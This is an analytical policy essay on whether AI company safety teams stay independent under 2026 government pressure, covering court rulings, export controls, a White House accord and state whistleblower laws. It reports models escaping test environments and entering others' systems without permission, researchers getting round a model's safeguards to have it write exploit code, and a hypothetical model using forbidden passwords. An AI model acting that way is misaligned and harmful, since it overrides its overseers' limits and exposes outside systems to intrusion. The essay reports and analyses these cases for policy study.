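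The firmest statement that the government's actions "have chilled speech" is a heading in Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The text below it refers more cautiously to "risking significant chilling effects". It describes contractors who feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and one Anthropic partner that switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These findings are good evidence of commercial fear, but they do not describe any safety team that cancelled a test, softened a report or stopped a project.

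Lin relied on a brief by 38 people who work on AI to assess the effect on researchers. They told her that punishing Anthropic would chill "professional debate" among those best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* that more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees had filed an earlier brief within hours of Anthropic's lawsuit on 9 March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Dean was among them. Hundreds of staff at both companies had also signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic.

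These documents can support either side. The signers know the field and had little to gain by helping a rival, so their prediction deserves weight. But they criticised the government publicly, some under their own names, while their employers were selling to it. They were evidently not silenced, but the briefs cannot show how many colleagues decided that signing was too risky.

In FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), civil liberties groups including EFF and the Cato Institute, which disagree on much else, argue more broadly that Claude's safeguards are themselves protected expression, because people at Anthropic chose them to reflect the company's values. On that view, a demand to remove a safeguard restricts speech directly, even if nobody becomes afraid to speak. The groups also warn that the sanction will "send a strong signal"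 to anyone who might disagree with the government, which is plausible but still a prediction.

### The appeals court's view in April

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. The judges wrote that Anthropic had not shown that "its speech has been chilled during the pendency of this litigation". They concluded that the harm from the alleged retaliation was financial.

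The two courts answered different questions. Lin had to decide whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute that they would. The appeals judges had to decide whether Anthropic needed emergency protection, so they looked for harm to the company's own speech in the weeks since it sued. Amodei had kept talking to the press during that time. An action can therefore meet Lin's test even if it does not deter its first target. Neither court was asked about the speech of safety staff at other companies, where a chilling effect would be most likely to go unnoticed.

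The D.C. Circuit also pointed to evidence that the refusal had helped Anthropic's business. Amodei had told employees that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. Managers at other companies may have learned that refusing the Pentagon can win customers, which would partly offset any fear. A less popular company, or one that gets a larger share of its revenue from the government, could not count on the same reception.

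One episode in the court record is relevant to what staff can safely write to each other. On 27 February, Amodei sent employees a memorandum that called OpenAI's agreed safeguards "safety theater" and much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "just straight up lies". An article that claimed to reproduce the memorandum came out on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations. Michael nonetheless cited the article in a sworn declaration. In April, the appeals judges quoted the phrase about lies as something Amodei had said "publicly".

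Safety work depends on candid internal writing, including blunt assessments of customers and risky uses. The government may reasonably consider a supplier's opinion of it once it learns that opinion, but this episode gives a company's lawyers a good reason to tell staff to put less in writing. No public evidence shows that any company has given that instruction.

### Is safety coming to mean service to the state?

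Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that internal safety teams have lost independence. He says officials first call a protection "woke", which makes it politically harder to keep, then offer contracts worth billions to companies that drop it. Each company accepts for fear that its rivals will, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. In his view, safety staff still do rigorous work, but it is aimed at making AI controllable by the state instead of protecting the public.

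Official documents support part of this. Hegseth used the "responsible AI" section of his January 2026 strategy to require "any lawful use", and the Commerce Department deleted "AI fairness" from the skills it asked research partners to have. National Law Review explains that in September the appeals court counted safety training as "manipulating" a model, whatever the developer's motive. A safety team's normal work can therefore now be treated as a security risk. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael welcomed the ruling and wrote that soldiers could rest easier with companies' views kept out of military command. According to the headline of another Intercept article, which Biddle links to, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no". If so, the department was asking to change both a contract and the model's trained behaviour, which safety staff help decide.

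Gregory's argument is weaker on what has happened inside companies. He lists the Microsoft and Superalignment teams as part of the pattern, but both closed before the campaign he describes. He also writes that Anthropic refused to remove "built-in safeguards" against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but both limits were contract terms. The prisoner's dilemma does not quite fit either, because in it a player who holds out alone would always do better by giving in. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but gained users and public support.

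If companies were turning safety work towards the state, as Gregory claims, outsiders should be able to see them cutting tests for harm to ordinary users, such as those on self-harm, fraud and discrimination, and adding tests of whether a model obeys official users. The published record does not show those cuts. Anthropic still tests how Claude responds to people who talk about suicide, and it reports the poor scores. Much of the remaining work protects both the state and the public, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens everyone. The shift Gregory describes is real in defence contracts and some federal documents, but companies' own testing shows little sign of it yet.

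### Did the pressure correct one-sided teams?

Officials such as David Sacks could give the opposite account of the same events, in which safety teams hired from a narrow circle and so tested carefully for the faults that circle cared about but missed others. Google's staff did not catch false images of Black Nazi soldiers before the launch. American users of both parties thought most models leaned left, and the developers had published little about it. Then, in July 2025, the White House made political slant a factor in federal purchasing, and within four months both OpenAI and Anthropic had published tests for it.

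By the four-part standard, this is among the better-supported effects on what staff study. The tests followed the order closely and addressed the exact fault officials had complained about, and Amodei discussed political bias in his public reply to the administration's criticism. The tests also added to the companies' testing. A user who wants a fair account of a political dispute benefits when developers measure whether their models give one.

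No document shows, however, that either company built its test because of the order. Independent researchers had been publishing results on slant since before 2025, and either company may have had its test internally long before publishing it.

Officials who wanted to correct one-sided teams would object to political slant in either direction, and it is not clear that these officials did. Trump's order named only ideas associated with the left, and xAI did not lose its Pentagon agreement over Grok's praise of Hitler. The argument also does not apply to the government's largest penalty, the one against Anthropic, because the company's two limits had nothing to do with whether Claude favoured a party. A company could hire staff with a wider range of political views and still conclude that a model was too unreliable to select targets on its own.

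### What has happened to each part of independence

OpenAI has clearly changed its safety teams' reporting line, and the available evidence suggests that managers were responsible. Less is known about budgets, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety staff. The most specific complaint, which Leike made in 2024, was about computing power.

The power to delay a release has weakened at Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause, though the link between that decision and the Pentagon is doubtful. The government's influence over a related power, keeping a finished model out of unsuitable uses, is well documented. A safety team at a company that accepts "any lawful use" can still warn against a particular use, but the company may have no contractual right to act on the warning.

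Staff complaints about limits on publishing have also mostly been about employers, not the government. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 partly because he thought the company restricted what he could publish too tightly. Anthropic has continued to publish unflattering results since the blacklisting, including Mythos 5.1's lower honesty under pressure. This is some evidence that government pressure hasn't discouraged Anthropic from publishing, though it has more reason to worry than any other company.

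Protection from reprisal is the most contested of the five. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the appeals court found that it had not. The government acted against the company, although Trump also publicly called its employees "Leftwing nut jobs". No official is known to have had a particular researcher dismissed or a particular study withdrawn. But a manager could drop a study to avoid trouble without being told to, and would probably leave no record of the reason.

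## Do the commitments and laws of 2026 protect safety teams?

The commitments and laws of 2026 protect some safety staff from their employers but almost nobody from the federal government. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would have internal teams to check their safety controls. The promise is not legally binding and does not limit how managers or officials may treat those teams. State laws give some employees firmer rights, and California's are the strongest.

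### The June export controls

In its first year, the second Trump administration dismantled "every meaningful AI safety effort" of the Biden years, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), though this is slightly overstated because CAISI kept testing models. The White House changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable models before release. Axios judged in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the order was more about cybersecurity and national security than AI safety in general.

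The Commerce Department soon went beyond voluntary measures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the department issued an order under export control law, which restricts what foreigners may obtain from the United States. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called this the first major use of export controls directly against AI models rather than chips.

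The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could check its claims by running the same requests on rival models.

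Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

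The government had now used national security powers against Anthropic for opposite reasons. The Pentagon had complained that Claude might refuse too much, and the Commerce Department acted because Fable 5 had refused too little. The second complaint could help safety staff show managers the consequences of a gap in the safeguards. But it also meant that officials decided which fault the staff worked on, and Anthropic considered that fault minor. The ban on foreign employees could also have kept some safety researchers away from the model they needed to fix.

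Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a full launch. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

### The incidents and the accord

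Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Infosecurity Magazine lists an incident at Meta and four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In a Quinnipiac University poll before the November elections, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" before he backed independent audits, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. She attributes the change to the coming election, which is plausible, though the incidents had also given him a better reason to worry.

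On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI, with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which has four layers:

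1. Internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, which makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work as intended.
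4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Due by | What each company promised |
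|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have a board committee meet to check compliance |

All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalty, no regulator and no procedure for deciding whether a company has complied. A company that misses a deadline risks bad publicity and annoying the officials who control contracts and export licences. Annoying them could be expensive, but they can choose which companies to punish.

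### How independent would these teams be?

The accord helps safety teams most through their reporting line. The people who run the controls, the internal team and the auditor all report to directors, so managers should find it harder to hide bad news. This arrangement is close to the internal audit that Gomez and colleagues recommended. But the directors answer to shareholders and may want a launch as much as the managers do. The companies also promised only to "aim" for a first meeting by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

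The accord covers little of the other four features of independence. The company appoints the internal team, and the accord does not restrict who may dismiss its members or cut its budget. The first layer lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems, but not group bias, political slant or surveillance. The list is not exhaustive, but a manager who needs to save money could cut the unlisted work first and still claim to honour the accord.

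The team also doesn't get the power to delay a release. The company must ensure that problems are fixed, but it could do so after releasing the model. A company could also give the job to its existing safety team, which would then be checking its own controls. The December wording makes this easier because it describes the team's task as monitoring "model safety", while the September text was about checking the controls.

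The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a standard testing method. The auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord text that The Western Journal quotes does not require anyone to publish the results or protect staff who report a fault.

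The accord also does not protect the companies from the government that asked for the teams. Four days before the signing, the D.C. Circuit treated safety training as a way of "manipulating" a model, and such manipulation can justify a supply chain risk designation. A company that honours the accord by training its model to refuse dangerous requests is doing what the court described. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force. He may supervise the accord fairly, but a safety team that objects to a military use could not regard him as neutral.

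Officials could also pressure a company over its choice of auditor. They have long distrusted evaluators linked to effective altruism, and David Sacks, who attended the September lunch, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", Eastland reported. Some likely auditors have already met CAISI, so this distrust may be weakening.

### What state law gives an employee

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law does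 not list journalists.

An employee who loses her job over such a report has strong rights in court. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

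Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report is not shown it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post workplace notices of employees' rights.

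SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what safety teams do. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without human oversight or escaping control. Someone who finds that a model rejects job applicants by race is probably not a covered employee, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an employee who objected to lawful mass surveillance would get little help from SB 53.

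New York at first went further than California, then weakened its law. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees from retaliation and barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have given a safety team a legal argument for stopping a launch. The amended version of March 2026 dropped both provisions and the annual audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Safety staff in New York must now rely on the state's general employment law. The RAISE Act still helps them indirectly by requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents quickly.

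Illinois copied most of California's protections and added an audit. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The White House accord lacks these rules. But Illinois is weaker than California on enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act gives employees no right to sue under it, and the fines in the engrossed bill do not cover retaliation.

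| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Specific ban on retaliation against safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right to sue under the act for retaliation | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
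| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can be more independent than a company's staff because they don't answer to its managers. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to using them before the accord, and both extended the arrangement in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

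OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators therefore have more freedom to publish than most internal staff, and a safety researcher whose managers ignore a finding may be glad that somebody else can see it. But they are less independent than bank examiners, because they are there at the companies' invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. They also have no power to stop a release. Redacting a report may be reasonable, since details of a model's hacking skills could help attackers, but readers cannot judge what was removed.

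### An example: a fault in a model that an agency wants

Suppose a Californian developer has promised a defence agency a new model by Friday. On Tuesday the safety team finds that in 3% of test runs the model uses passwords it was told not to use. The team wants three more weeks. The agency is fighting off a cyberattack and wants the model now, despite the fault.

Under the accord, the team can take its finding to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the fault. But managers could deliver the model on Friday, add a warning to the system prompt and plan to retrain it next month without breaking their promise. An embedded evaluator could describe the fault in a later report, though the company might redact details of the agency's systems.

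One engineer on the team thinks this is reckless and considers going to the attorney general. California's law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the fault creates a danger of catastrophe on the scale the law defines. It might protect her if the model could break into a power grid, but probably not if it only opens the wrong files.

Her company's safety framework may help her more. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so if her company's rules out releasing a model with such a fault, she can report the delivery as a violation. But the company could apparently rewrite the framework on Wednesday and publish the change, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a large defence contract can be worth.

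The federal contract may also be an obstacle, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Friday deadline would not conflict with the employee's right to report. A clause that barred the company from showing its test results to anyone outside the federal government might, and the company could argue that she may not report to the state. She could still report to a federal authority, but that might be the agency that wants the model.

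If her managers instead agree with her and delay the delivery, the agency might cancel the contract or call the company a security risk. None of the three state laws protects the company in either case. It would have to rely on the constitutional arguments that succeeded before Judge Lin and failed in the D.C. Circuit.

The June export controls make the choice even harder. If the Commerce Department hears about the fault, it might order the company to withdraw the model from every foreign customer, as it did over the Amazon report. That could be the right decision, but managers who fear it have a reason to tell as few people as possible about serious faults, and a safety team works badly when that information is restricted.

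### Self-policing or regulation?

When Trump signed his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he argued against state regulation by saying that companies cannot seek approval in "California, New York and various other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He has also argued that AI companies should police themselves. Speed is a good argument for self-policing. The accord's teams and auditors are due three months after its signing, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Models and testing methods also change so quickly that a detailed law could require companies to run outdated tests while foreign rivals moved ahead.

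Self-policing also gives officials fewer legal powers over safety work. If an office could refuse to license a model for weak safeguards, it might also refuse to license a model whose answers it considered "woke".

Critics answer that companies will keep a promise only while it is convenient if breaking it carries no penalty. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports this view. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, wants mandatory outside audits and a ban on silencing whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord takes a lighter approach than Trump did in June, although public concern had grown since then.

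*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the government already controls releases and does so in secret. Officials reportedly finished the framework for the June order in August but did not publish it. After the export controls, a developer could hardly treat officials' requests as optional. The think tank worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. It has no evidence that they have, and it concedes that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

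Both criticisms can be right, because the companies have few enforceable duties while officials have broad powers and few published rules for using them. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it switched its models off, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that would write recent state laws into national law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

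Support from two of the largest developers weakens the claim that any regulation would cripple the industry, though Sacks would reply that large companies can afford rules that small ones cannot. The accord acknowledges that its steps may one day become law. If Congress did no more than make the four layers compulsory, safety staff would gain a secure place in the company but no protection from officials. To protect them from officials, the law would also have to bar agencies from punishing a developer because its safety team reported a fault or asked for a delay.
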